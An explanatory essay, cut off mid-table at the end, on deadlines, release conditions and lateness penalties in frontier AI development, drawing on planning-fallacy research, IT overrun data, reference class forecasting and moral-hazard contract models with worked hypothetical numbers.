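# Deadlines, penalties and dated safety commitments for overconfident AI developers

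## Deadlines, release conditions and penalties in AI development

A schedule-linked commitment is a promise or contract term whose consequences depend on when a party does something. Construction contracts often include them. For example, a builder who opens a road late may owe the client a sum for every day of delay. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make such commitments too, mostly as public promises. They promise to have auditors in place by a certain month, or to publish an analysis within a set number of days after a worrying finding. They also plan a date for releasing a model to users, and before then they have to fit in the safety work, which includes evaluations, adversarial testing, safeguards and reports.

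Dated commitments depend on forecasts, and people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A developer that makes this mistake will accept dates it cannot meet. It can then pay for the delay, move the date or do less of the work. If the work is safety testing, doing less of it defeats the purpose of the commitment.

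### From a trained model to a release

Release practice differs between companies, and most of it is private. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives one of the fuller public accounts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A developer first trains a model on a large body of data, then trains it further to shape its behaviour. Staff may start using it inside the company well before the public can. Testers run capability evaluations, which are structured attempts to find out whether the model could, for example, help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Much of this work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, because a poor score from a badly prompted model is weak evidence of what it can't do. Other teams build safeguards, which at Anthropic include classifiers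 (separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers) and red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weak points.

A required approval is one kind of release condition, meaning a test result or signature without which a model is not released, whatever the date. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and draft each report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. These reports do not accompany each new model. A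 public release needs its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly.

Much of the safety work comes at the end of this sequence because testers need the model that will ship. If engineers retrain it in the final week, the earlier results describe a different model. Suppose a developer plans twelve weeks of training and four of testing, and training overruns by three weeks. If the release date doesn't change, the testers have one week left, although nobody decided to cut testing. Commercial pressure also makes it harder to protect time for testing. Anthropic admits that some of its safety work is hard to prioritise because it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

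Some safety work can start early, although the final round of tests mostly cannot. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) described safeguards that its teams were already building for more advanced models, along with monitoring that would continue after release.

### Four kinds of date

The word "deadline" covers several different things here, and a developer can be on time for one and late for another.

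The developer chooses the release date, and others plan around it. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider whether their timelines should allow for those days. No one has to test for the full 30 days.

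A dated safety goal is a named piece of safety work with a published target date. Anthropic's safety roadmap contains such goals, as does the follow-up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

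A developer violates an earliest permitted release date by releasing a model too soon. The June order does not bind developers to such a date, but two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would create one. MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that the bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

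A capability-triggered deadline has no date until someone makes the finding that triggers it. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. These risks are sabotage by a misaligned model and the automation of research. One weakness is that Anthropic makes the determination itself, so if it is slow or reluctant to do so, the deadline is postponed without breaking the rule.

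| Kind of date | Who sets it | What missing it costs | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | The developer's executives | Delayed revenue, ground lost to rivals | Nobody formally; investors and customers apply pressure | The planned release to trusted partners from which the June 2026 order counts back |
| Dated safety goal | The developer, sometimes after talks with government | Reputation | Nobody with a power to fine | Outside auditors by the end of 2026, under the White House Accord |
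| Earliest permitted release date | A legislature or regulator | A breach of federal rules, if the bill passes | The Commerce Department and the NSA, under the bill | The 30-day review in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill |
| Capability-triggered date | The developer, in its own policy | A finding of noncompliance | The developer's board, with a roughly yearly outside check on procedure | Anthropic's 30 days to publish a risk analysis |

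At present, missing a release date costs an AI developer much more money than missing an audit date. Shipping a month late means losing a month of sales, but an audit that finishes a month late only damages the developer's credibility, perhaps not by much. When the two dates conflict, developers are likely to delay the audit.

Anthropic had promised to repeat its evaluations every three months, but in 2024 it finished one round three days late. The company said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That reasoning is plausible, since three days of better testing may well be worth more than punctuality, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline that it had itself missed.

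### Three errors, and two things that resemble them

Overconfidence means believing that one's plan, ability or estimate is better than it is. For schedules, it helps to separate three errors. The examples below use invented numbers for a team that has to complete a round of safety tests.

The team expects to need four weeks, but its previous rounds took six on average, and this one will too. This tendency to underestimate how long a task will take is called the planning fallacy. In experiments, it is strongest for long, complicated tasks and disappears or even reverses for short, simple ones.

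A team may also overrate its own influence. For example, it may know that it has a 60% chance of running late but believe that a burst of weekend work would cut this to 10%, when the true figure is 40%. The evidence that people in general overrate their influence is weaker. People with very little control often think they have some, but people with a lot of control tend to underestimate it.

A team can be overconfident by giving too narrow a range, which psychologists call overprecision. Suppose a team's central guess of six weeks is right, but it claims to be 90% sure of finishing in five and a half to six and a half weeks, when a well-calibrated 90% range would be four to ten. When psychologists ask people for ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten, the ranges often contain it only about half the time. A team with this problem may leave no slack for delays, even if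 its estimates are right on average.

Economists sometimes distinguish overconfidence from optimism. In *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, Sinander (2024) reserves "overconfidence" for overrating one's influence on an outcome and uses "optimism" for expecting too good an outcome. He shows that the two affect people's choice of contract differently. If two otherwise similar developers can each choose between a flat fee and a fee that depends on results, the more confident one will take the variable fee whenever the other would. A more optimistic developer prefers steeper contracts, which shift pay towards good outcomes. These choices show only that one party is more confident than another, so an observer needs independent evidence of how much a party's effort achieves before calling that party overconfident.

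A deliberate underestimate can look identical to a sincere one from outside. A team might privately expect tests to take six weeks but say four to get the project approved. A procrastinating team correctly estimates six weeks, has eight available, and starts when only four remain. The tests finish late in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Records of past overruns may correct a sincere mistake, though they won't help if the team already knew the truth. A procrastinating team already has a good estimate and needs a reason to start. One rough test of sincerity is to propose a charge for each day of delay. A sincere optimist should sign readily, whereas someone who understated the time on purpose has reason to resist or ask for a later date. A cautious, honest developer might also resist.

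### Principals, agents and moral hazard

Economists call the party that wants a job done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Moral hazard is the problem that the principal cannot see how much effort the agent makes or what the effort goes into. For example, a homeowner can see when a roofer finishes the roof, but will not know whether the joints are sealed properly until it rains.

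In most of these relationships the developer is an agent, and it has several principals. Investors want a return, sometimes under funding terms that include dates. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) mentions Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which would add public shareholders to this group. Customers pay for a product that works and does no harm. The government did not hire the developer, but it acts for a public that bears some of the risk. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, used the phrase "cop on the beat" for this role, as MeriTalk reported in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A company's board is the agent of the investors and the principal of the executives, who are in turn the principals of the testing team. These parties want different things; for example, an investor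 may gain from an early release that a government would rather postpone.

Effort in safety testing is particularly hard to see from outside. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed this itself and thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously understated what the model could do. But an outsider who knew only that the tests were complete, and when they were completed, could not have known that these techniques were missing.

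The standard economic model of moral hazard, which Sinander takes as his starting point, makes the problem precise. The agent picks an effort level *e*, which costs *C(e)*. Each possible outcome *s* then occurs with probability *P<sub>e</sub>(s)*, and the contract pays *w(s)*, which the agent values at *u(w(s))*. The agent chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible:

$$-C(e) + \sum_{s} P_e(s)\,u(w(s))$$

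The probabilities in the formula are the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, so a penalty that is too weak for one overconfident developer can be more than enough for another. Suppose a developer owes $1 million if its tests finish late, and the weekend work from the earlier example would cost $150,000. The work actually lowers the chance of lateness from 60% to 40%, which saves $200,000 on average, so it is worth doing. A developer with the planning fallacy might put the chance of lateness at 20% without the work and 10% with it. It would then expect to save only $100,000 and skip the work. A developer that overrates its influence might believe the work cuts the chance from 60% to 10%. It would then expect to save $500,000 and do the work even at twice the price.

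The developer can also avoid the charge more cheaply by running fewer tests. If the principal observes only the finishing date, the developer loses nothing under the contract for this.

### Who fines a late developer?

None of the AI commitments described so far ties a payment or a fine to finishing safety work by a date. The White House Accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and President Trump called it "morally binding". The government finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what times it set. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, the stated consequence is that the miss would "reflect poorly" on the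 company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

Incident reporting is closer to an obligation. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The duty also applies only after an incident, so it does not require developers to finish tests on time.

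Private contracts could contain stronger terms, and outsiders may not know about them. Statutes can carry penalties that voluntary policies lack, and companies may handle them separately. Anthropic, for instance, covers California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in its own compliance documents. But a fine for breaking a disclosure rule is quite different from a contract that sets a charge for each week testing is late. The evidence on how such charges change behaviour comes from other industries, such as road building and drug review, where money or law has backed deadlines for much longer.

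## Estimating how far a plan will overrun

Anyone who sets a date or a penalty for safety work needs to estimate how long the work will take. The developer's own plan is likely to be too short. Records of similar work can show by how much, although AI developers publish very few of them.

### Why people underestimate their own tasks

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the first description of the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even after missing many schedules, and they cited a 1970 study of engineers who did the same with power-station repairs. They thought these underestimates came from the question planners ask themselves. A planner using an "internal approach" thinks through the parts of the particular job and what might go wrong with them,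 while one using an "external approach" asks how long jobs of that kind usually take.

The internal approach goes wrong partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose a safety test depends on ten things, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, which is much higher than most people would guess from looking at each risk separately. Planners often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that they add too little because they start from the original figure and don't adjust it enough. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that the fallacy often persists when people are penalised for underestimating, though they gave no experimental evidence.

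In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days. Asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average of 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average. Only 30% finished by their best-guess date, and slightly under half by their worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger.

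The students' guesses were still useful, because those who predicted a later date generally finished later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A forecaster who is reliably optimistic but can tell a long job from a short one mainly needs to multiply their estimates by a constant. On average, these students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted.

In the second study, which covered everyday jobs such as essays and bicycle repairs, Buehler and colleagues told some students in advance that their predictions would be compared with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to look good. On average, participants were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the predicted time, but they finished only 37% of them by then. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of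 their thoughts were plans for the task ahead, about 7% concerned their own past experience, and only 3% were about possible obstacles.

Deadlines strongly affected when people finished. In the fourth study, the researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a randomly assigned deadline of one week or two. The students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. Likewise, an AI developer that adds weeks to a test schedule may delay the testing without doing more of it, unless someone also sets a start date.

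Outside observers, by contrast, overestimated how long the work would take. In the fifth study, other students read about people from the fourth who had not yet done the computer assignment, and predicted when they would finish. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. About half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the assignment. But the observers were no more accurate. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the assignment, a difference that could be due to chance.

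This suggests that an outside auditor's estimate won't necessarily be more accurate than the developer's. For safety testing, though, I expect most principals to prefer the auditor's tendency to overestimate, since testers who finish early can run more tests or give back the unused time.

Planning errors of this kind extend well beyond students. *Backward planning*, a later paper on time predictions, cites studies in which people underestimated how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks would take.

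### How late large projects run

Building a test system or a safeguard for a frontier model is more like a large software project than a thesis, which one person controls. Researchers also have much more data on large software projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared plans with results for 1,471 IT projects, most of them at US public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, which many organisations could absorb. But one project in six went, on average, 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule.

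Projects often ran late even when they stayed close to budget. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a working paper on the same data, put the average schedule overrun for all the projects at 55%, not far below the 68% for the sixth with the worst cost overruns. The typical project in *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT, cost what its planners expected but took 24% longer. A principal who watches only a developer's spending could therefore miss a delay.

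The averages also vary by source. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a review of ten earlier surveys that found a schedule overrun of 22%. They also note that academics have criticised the best-known alarming figures, from the Standish Group, for drawing too heavily on failures.

The largest of these datasets shows why an average can mislead. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects and divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost. The median ratio was 1.0, so about half the projects came in at or under budget, but the mean was 1.8 because a few ran far over. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

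They found that large cost overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Schedule overruns, which they could check for 962 projects, also have a long tail, but a thinner one. On their fitted curves, each doubling of the ratio of actual to planned cost makes an overrun about two and a half times rarer, while each doubling of the ratio for time makes it about five times rarer. By this estimate, roughly one in four projects that finish more than 8% late would take more than twice as long as planned.

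Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail arises because a project's parts depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which a problem in one spread to those connected to it, and the total overruns again followed a power law. Safety testing has similar dependencies. If the software that runs the tests breaks, every test that uses it has to wait.

The real tail may be worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data, and firms that track their projects carefully may also run them better. The dataset also leaves out cancelled projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe one, a British scheme to pay benefits through post offices. It was due in January 1999, and when its sponsors cancelled it that May, the latest forecast was that it would finish three years late.

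### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying the external approach. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes three steps: collect a sample of similar projects, work out the distribution of their results, and compare the new project with that distribution. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, Britain and Denmark required this method for big public projects by 2011.

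In a hypothetical example, a developer plans an eight-week safety evaluation and finds records of ten earlier ones. It divides the time each one took by the planned time and gets, in ascending order, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0. Only two of the ten finished within their planned time. The developer then multiplies its eight weeks by the ratio that matches how confident it wants to be of finishing on time.

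| Basis for the schedule | Multiple of the plan | Length of the new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 1.0 | 8 weeks |
| The median of past evaluations | 1.45 | 11.6 weeks |
| The average | 1.62 | 13 weeks |
| Long enough for eight in ten | 2.0 | 16 weeks |
| Long enough for nine in ten | 2.4 | 19.2 weeks |
| Long enough for all ten | 3.0 | 24 weeks |

The median is a sensible basis for a best guess, but a developer that promises 11.6 weeks will be late about half the time. A public commitment of 16 weeks is safer.

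Even 16 weeks is a little optimistic, because ten cases are a small sample. If the new evaluation is one more draw from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all eleven are ranked by overrun. Its chance of finishing within 16 weeks is then 8 in 11, or 73%. To get above 80%, the developer would have to allow 19.2 weeks. The new evaluation also has a 1 in 11 chance of overrunning by more than any of the previous ten.

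The team may object that this evaluation is simpler than the others. Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure, which has five steps, makes room for such knowledge. After choosing the class and finding its distribution, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho\,(\text{own estimate} - \text{class average})$$

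Here *ρ* is the correlation between past estimates and results. It is 1 if the estimates were perfect and 0 if they were worthless. Where there are no good records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could say which of two cases would come out higher. Suppose the team can tell which of two evaluations will overrun more 70% of the time. Doubling 0.7 and subtracting 1 gives 0.4 as a rough value for *ρ*. The team believes it will finish on plan, a multiple of 1.0, and the class average is 1.62. The corrected multiple is 1.62 + 0.4 × (1.0 − 1.62), or about 1.37, which makes the forecast 11 weeks.

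The team's knowledge does much less to narrow the range. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of *ρ* multiplies the range's width by √(1 − *ρ*²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only about 8%. A team with good reasons to expect an easier job should still prepare for nearly the full spread of past overruns.

Nobody had systematically evaluated Kahneman and Tversky's procedure when they suggested it. Buehler and colleagues tested a simpler, related procedure in their fourth study. Some students only recalled how close to past deadlines they had finished, and they stayed as optimistic as before. Others also had to work out when they would finish the new assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, and 60% of them finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of students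 who had no such prompt. But the typical error stayed at about two days, because more of them now finished earlier than they had predicted.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg also mention a review of 15 studies that compared experts' estimates with formal models and found neither clearly better. The method's main benefit may be that it keeps a developer's estimates from all erring in the same direction. That is still very useful to a principal setting a date, even if nobody can predict which evaluation will run late.

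### Which past projects count as similar?

To estimate an overrun, a developer has to choose between a few past projects that closely match the planned one and many that match it loosely. Its last three evaluations may closely resemble the next one, but it can learn almost nothing about rare, severe delays from three cases. It can learn much more about them from thousands of IT projects, but building a payroll system is very different from testing an AI model for knowledge of biological weapons.

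Fast technical change makes the choice harder. A test from two years ago may have involved a chatbot answering questions, while the next may involve agents that work on a task for hours. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns. The number of weeks depends on the technology, but the percentage by which a plan falls short also reflects how realistic the planners are, which may change more slowly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues provide some support for this. They studied projects from 2002 to 2014, when computing changed greatly, and found no significant change in the size of cost overruns.

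This support is limited because it concerns costs, and because AI may be changing faster than business software did. A developer could check by comparing its recent overruns with its older ones. If they differ a lot, it should rely more on the recent ones and widen its range to allow for the smaller sample.

A developer may also be tempted to choose the comparison cases that give a convenient answer. Suppose the hypothetical developer dismisses its three worst evaluations as unusual, perhaps because a contractor quit during one of them. The median of the remaining seven is 1.2, and the forecast drops from 11.6 weeks to 9.6. Buehler and colleagues found that people tend to explain their own lateness this way. Students who finished late gave causes that they considered more temporary, and more specific to the task, than students who finished on time did. But the next evaluation can have its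 own unusual problem, so someone outside the team should choose the comparison cases before seeing what schedule they would produce.

The records can also make the developer's past plans look more accurate than they were. If testers dropped half their tests to meet a release date, the evaluation may appear in the log as having taken as long as planned. Each entry should include what the testers planned to do and what they completed, and the developer should treat the full length of a shortened evaluation as unknown.

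### What is known of AI developers

Frontier developers do not routinely publish the planned and actual lengths of their safety tests, so outsiders cannot build such a table for them. One Anthropic evaluation round finished three days late, but that is a single case. The company's stated confidence in its safety goals will be more informative once enough of those goals have fallen due. The remaining evidence is indirect.

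In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, programmers would expect a job that takes ten hours without AI to take 7.6 hours with it, but it would take 11.9.

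Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' study could look at a person's past record, but tools this new had little record to look at.

In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that programmers from the first trial who took part in a later one worked about 18% faster with AI, while new recruits worked about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include a small slowdown. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore weak evidence about current tools. But experienced people in that trial misjudged how a new tool affected their own work, even after using it. A safety team that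 shortens its schedule because a new AI assistant will write the tests could make the same mistake.

By contrast, one of OpenAI's capability goals did not obviously slip. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had done so. It defines the term as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is weak evidence of good forecasting, since OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the result. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

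Forecasts about the whole field seem to be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, and models can improve on them faster than they become useful at work. Most of these experts were predicting other people's results, so the planning fallacy did not apply to them directly.

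These findings are compatible. One slow part can delay a whole safety evaluation because every necessary part must be finished, whereas a capability arrives as soon as one of many competing attempts succeeds, so a single fast team can bring the date forward. No study mentioned here directly tests this possible explanation, but it is a reason to forecast safety work and capabilities separately, without assuming that a developer who is late with one will be late with the other.

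### When both forecasts are wrong

Suppose a developer is building tests and safeguards for a capability that its models do not yet have. It expects the work to take 12 weeks. It also expects to have a model with the capability in 20 weeks, and plans to use the next four weeks for the final tests and then release the model.

If the preparation takes 1.45 times as long as planned, it will be ready after 17.4 weeks. The model is not due until week 20, so the testers keep their four weeks. They also keep them if the preparation is on time but the model arrives in week 15. But if the preparation is late and the model is early, the release moves up to week 19 and the testers have only 1.6 weeks. The developer might make either error alone several times without losing testing time, and conclude that its schedule has enough slack.

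A model can also arrive early in this sense if training ends on schedule but the model is more capable than anyone expected. The testers then need tools they had planned to build for the next model.

The developer can protect itself by using a cautious estimate of how long the safety work will take and an early estimate of when the capability will arrive. With the multiple of 2.0 from the earlier example, it should allow 24 weeks for the preparation. If the model could plausibly arrive in week 15, the preparation needs to start nine weeks sooner than planned, or the release has to wait until the preparation and the final tests are finished.

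## Setting a lateness penalty for an overconfident developer

A principal that has estimated a developer's likely overrun may want to set a penalty for finishing late. But the developer weighs the penalty by how likely it thinks it is to be late, so if it feels almost certain of finishing on time, even a large penalty may not change its plan.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can spend $3 million on extra test capacity, meaning more computers and staff for its safety tests. Without the capacity it has a 60% chance of finishing late, and with it a 20% chance. A developer that knows these odds and cares only about its average costs will buy the capacity if 40% of the penalty is at least $3 million, so the penalty has to reach $7.5 million. In general:

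$$\text{smallest effective penalty} = \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{fall in the chance of lateness that the developer expects}}$$

An optimistic developer might estimate its chance of being late at 10% without the capacity and 5% with it. Because it expects the capacity to lower that chance by only five percentage points, it won't buy until the penalty reaches $60 million.

| Penalty for lateness | Average cost to an accurate planner | Average cost the optimist expects | Average cost the optimist really bears |
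|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | $3M (doesn't buy) | $0.5M | $3M (doesn't buy) |
| $10M | $5M (buys) | $1M | $6M (doesn't buy) |
| $30M | $9M (buys) | $3M | $18M (doesn't buy) |
| $60M | $15M (buys) | $6M | $15M (buys) |

Between $7.5 million and $60 million, a higher penalty takes more money from the optimist without changing what it does. Even if the optimist thought the extra capacity would remove all risk of lateness, it would expect to gain only ten percentage points, so the penalty would have to reach $30 million to change its decision.

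The principal could set the penalty at $60 million, but a small developer might be unable to pay it. An accurate planner facing the same penalty would spend up to $600,000 to cut its chance of lateness by one percentage point, which could be far more than that reduction is worth.

The optimist may also react badly to the penalty. It thought it had a 5% chance of owing $60 million, when the true chance was 20%. Fischer and Grosch (2025) study overconfident people whose pay falls short of what they expected. In their framework, such a person can reduce the disappointment by breaching the contract, but feels guilty for doing so. A developer in this position might be tempted to report unfinished tests as finished.

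A principal that can see whether the developer has the extra capacity doesn't need a penalty for this purpose. It can require the purchase, or pay for it, whatever the developer believes about its own odds. Penalties are more useful for things the principal can't see, such as how early the team starts preparing.

### When the developer overrates its influence

Now suppose the extra capacity only cuts the chance of lateness from 60% to 50%, but the developer believes the chance will fall to 5%. The developer will buy the capacity once the penalty reaches about $5.5 million, whereas an accurate planner would buy it only once the penalty reached $30 million. At a penalty of $10 million, this developer spends $3 million to reduce its expected penalty by $1 million.

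Whether that is a waste depends on how much harm a late finish does. If the harm is $10 million, the extra capacity prevents only $1 million of it on average, so the principal should want a lower penalty. If the harm is $40 million, the capacity is worth buying, and the developer, because of its mistake, buys it at a penalty too low to persuade an accurate planner.

A principal that knows only that a developer is "overconfident" therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the penalty. It should ask the developer to estimate its chance of being late with the measure and without it, because the difference between the two estimates determines how the developer will respond to the penalty.

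By Sinander's definitions, the developer that puts its chance of lateness at 10% is optimistic but not overconfident, while the one that overrates its influence is both. One of Sinander's examples separates the two errors neatly. In that example, it costs an agent *α*(*p* − *β*)² to succeed with probability *p*. Here *β* is the chance of success without special effort, and *α* sets how fast the cost rises as the agent tries to do better. A more optimistic agent has a higher *β*, and a more confident one has a lower *α*. If failure carries a penalty *L*, the agent's best choice is

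$$p = \beta + \frac{L}{2\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The second term is the agent's response to the penalty, and it depends on confidence alone. Optimism only weakens the response when *β* is so close to 1 that little room for improvement remains.

### Contracts with overconfident agents

De la Rosa (2007), in *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, works out which contracts a principal and an overconfident agent would sign. Their project either succeeds or fails, and for this purpose success can mean finishing the tests on time. The agent believes that effort raises the chance of success from *q̃* to *q̃* + *ṽ*. The principal believes different figures, *q* and *q* + *v*. Each knows that the other disagrees, and neither is persuaded. The agent makes the effort if

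$$\tilde{v}\,[u(s_1) - u(s_0)] \ge c$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are its pay after success and failure, *u* is the value it places on that pay, and *c* is the cost of the effort. The base chance *q̃* doesn't appear in the condition. For a developer that cares only about average costs, the term in brackets is simply the penalty. The optimist in the example above has a *ṽ* of 0.05, and the developer that overrates its influence has a *ṽ* of 0.55. De la Rosa describes an agent much like the optimist, who believes he has the "Midas touch". He thinks the project will succeed because he is involved, so he underrates what his effort adds.

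Overconfidence affects the contract in two ways. An agent that overrates how much its effort helps will work hard for a smaller reward, which de la Rosa calls the incentive effect. The wager effect arises because the two sides disagree about the odds and are, in effect, betting on the finishing date. With the extra capacity, the optimist thinks a $60 million penalty will cost it $3 million on average, while a principal who knows the true odds expects to collect $12 million. If the principal adds $7 million to the developer's fee in exchange for the penalty, the developer expects to come out $1 million ahead after paying for the capacity, and the principal expects to gain $5 million.

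The incentive effect dominates if the agent is only slightly overconfident overall. If several principals compete to hire it, an agent that slightly overrates its effort can benefit from the mistake, because the smaller reward exposes it to less risk. If the agent is very overconfident, the wager effect dominates, and the agent bears too much risk because its contract sets higher stakes than are needed to motivate it.

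An optimistic developer may therefore agree to the very large penalty it needs, but only if a client pays it to take the risk. No client pays AI developers to take that risk when they make public safety promises, and a legislature that imposed a penalty would have to work out the right size itself.

Small rewards for punctuality sometimes work surprisingly well. In 1995 Continental Airlines offered each hourly employee $65 for every month in which the airline ranked among the top five for on-time performance. De la Rosa says that overconfidence could explain why such a small bonus was enough. But he also cites a study that attributes the airline's success to employees monitoring one another, and we can't tell from that success which explanation is right.

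### Why optimistic forecasts persist

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) suggests that people who repeatedly miss their dates keep making optimistic forecasts because optimism is pleasant. Someone who expects an easy job dreads it less, and the bad plan causes trouble only later.

In the model, a person spreads a job over two periods. The discomfort of working rises with the square of the amount done in a period, so an even split is the least unpleasant. The person does half the work they expect the job to take in the first period and the rest in the second. During the first period they also dread the second, in proportion to how unpleasant they expect it to be.

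The table applies a simple version of the model to a job that really takes 12 units of work.

| Total work the person expects | Work in first period | Work in second period | Discomfort of working | Dread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 72.5 | 30.25 | 102.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 99 |

A little optimism, such as expecting 11 units instead of the true 12, adds only 0.5 to the discomfort of working and reduces the dread by 5.75. The sum of discomfort and dread is lowest when the person expects 8 units, a third less than the truth. Brunnermeier and colleagues suppose that people know the real odds at some subconscious level and hold the more pleasant belief anyway.

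A reward for speed gives people another reason to be optimistic, because they can look forward to the money. Suppose each unit of work left for the second period costs the person 6. An accurate planner would raise their first-period work from 6 units to 7.5. The optimist would raise theirs only from 4 to 5, and would expect the whole job to take 7 units instead of 8. A lateness penalty could likewise get an optimist to start somewhat earlier while making their forecast less accurate. A reward for accurate forecasts makes people less optimistic, because optimism then loses them money.

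The model describes one person's feelings. A company doesn't dread its work, although the staff who write its schedule may.

### What the experiments found

Brunnermeier and colleagues compared the model with earlier published psychology experiments. In one, Byram (1997) asked people to predict how long they would take to fold an origami figure. Some received a flat $3, while others received $4, $2, $1 or nothing, depending on which quarter of the group they finished in. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) ran a similar experiment with anagrams. In one part, everyone earned more for working quickly, and some could also earn $2 for predicting their time to within a minute, or $4 for predicting it to within 30 seconds.

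| Task | Payment | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
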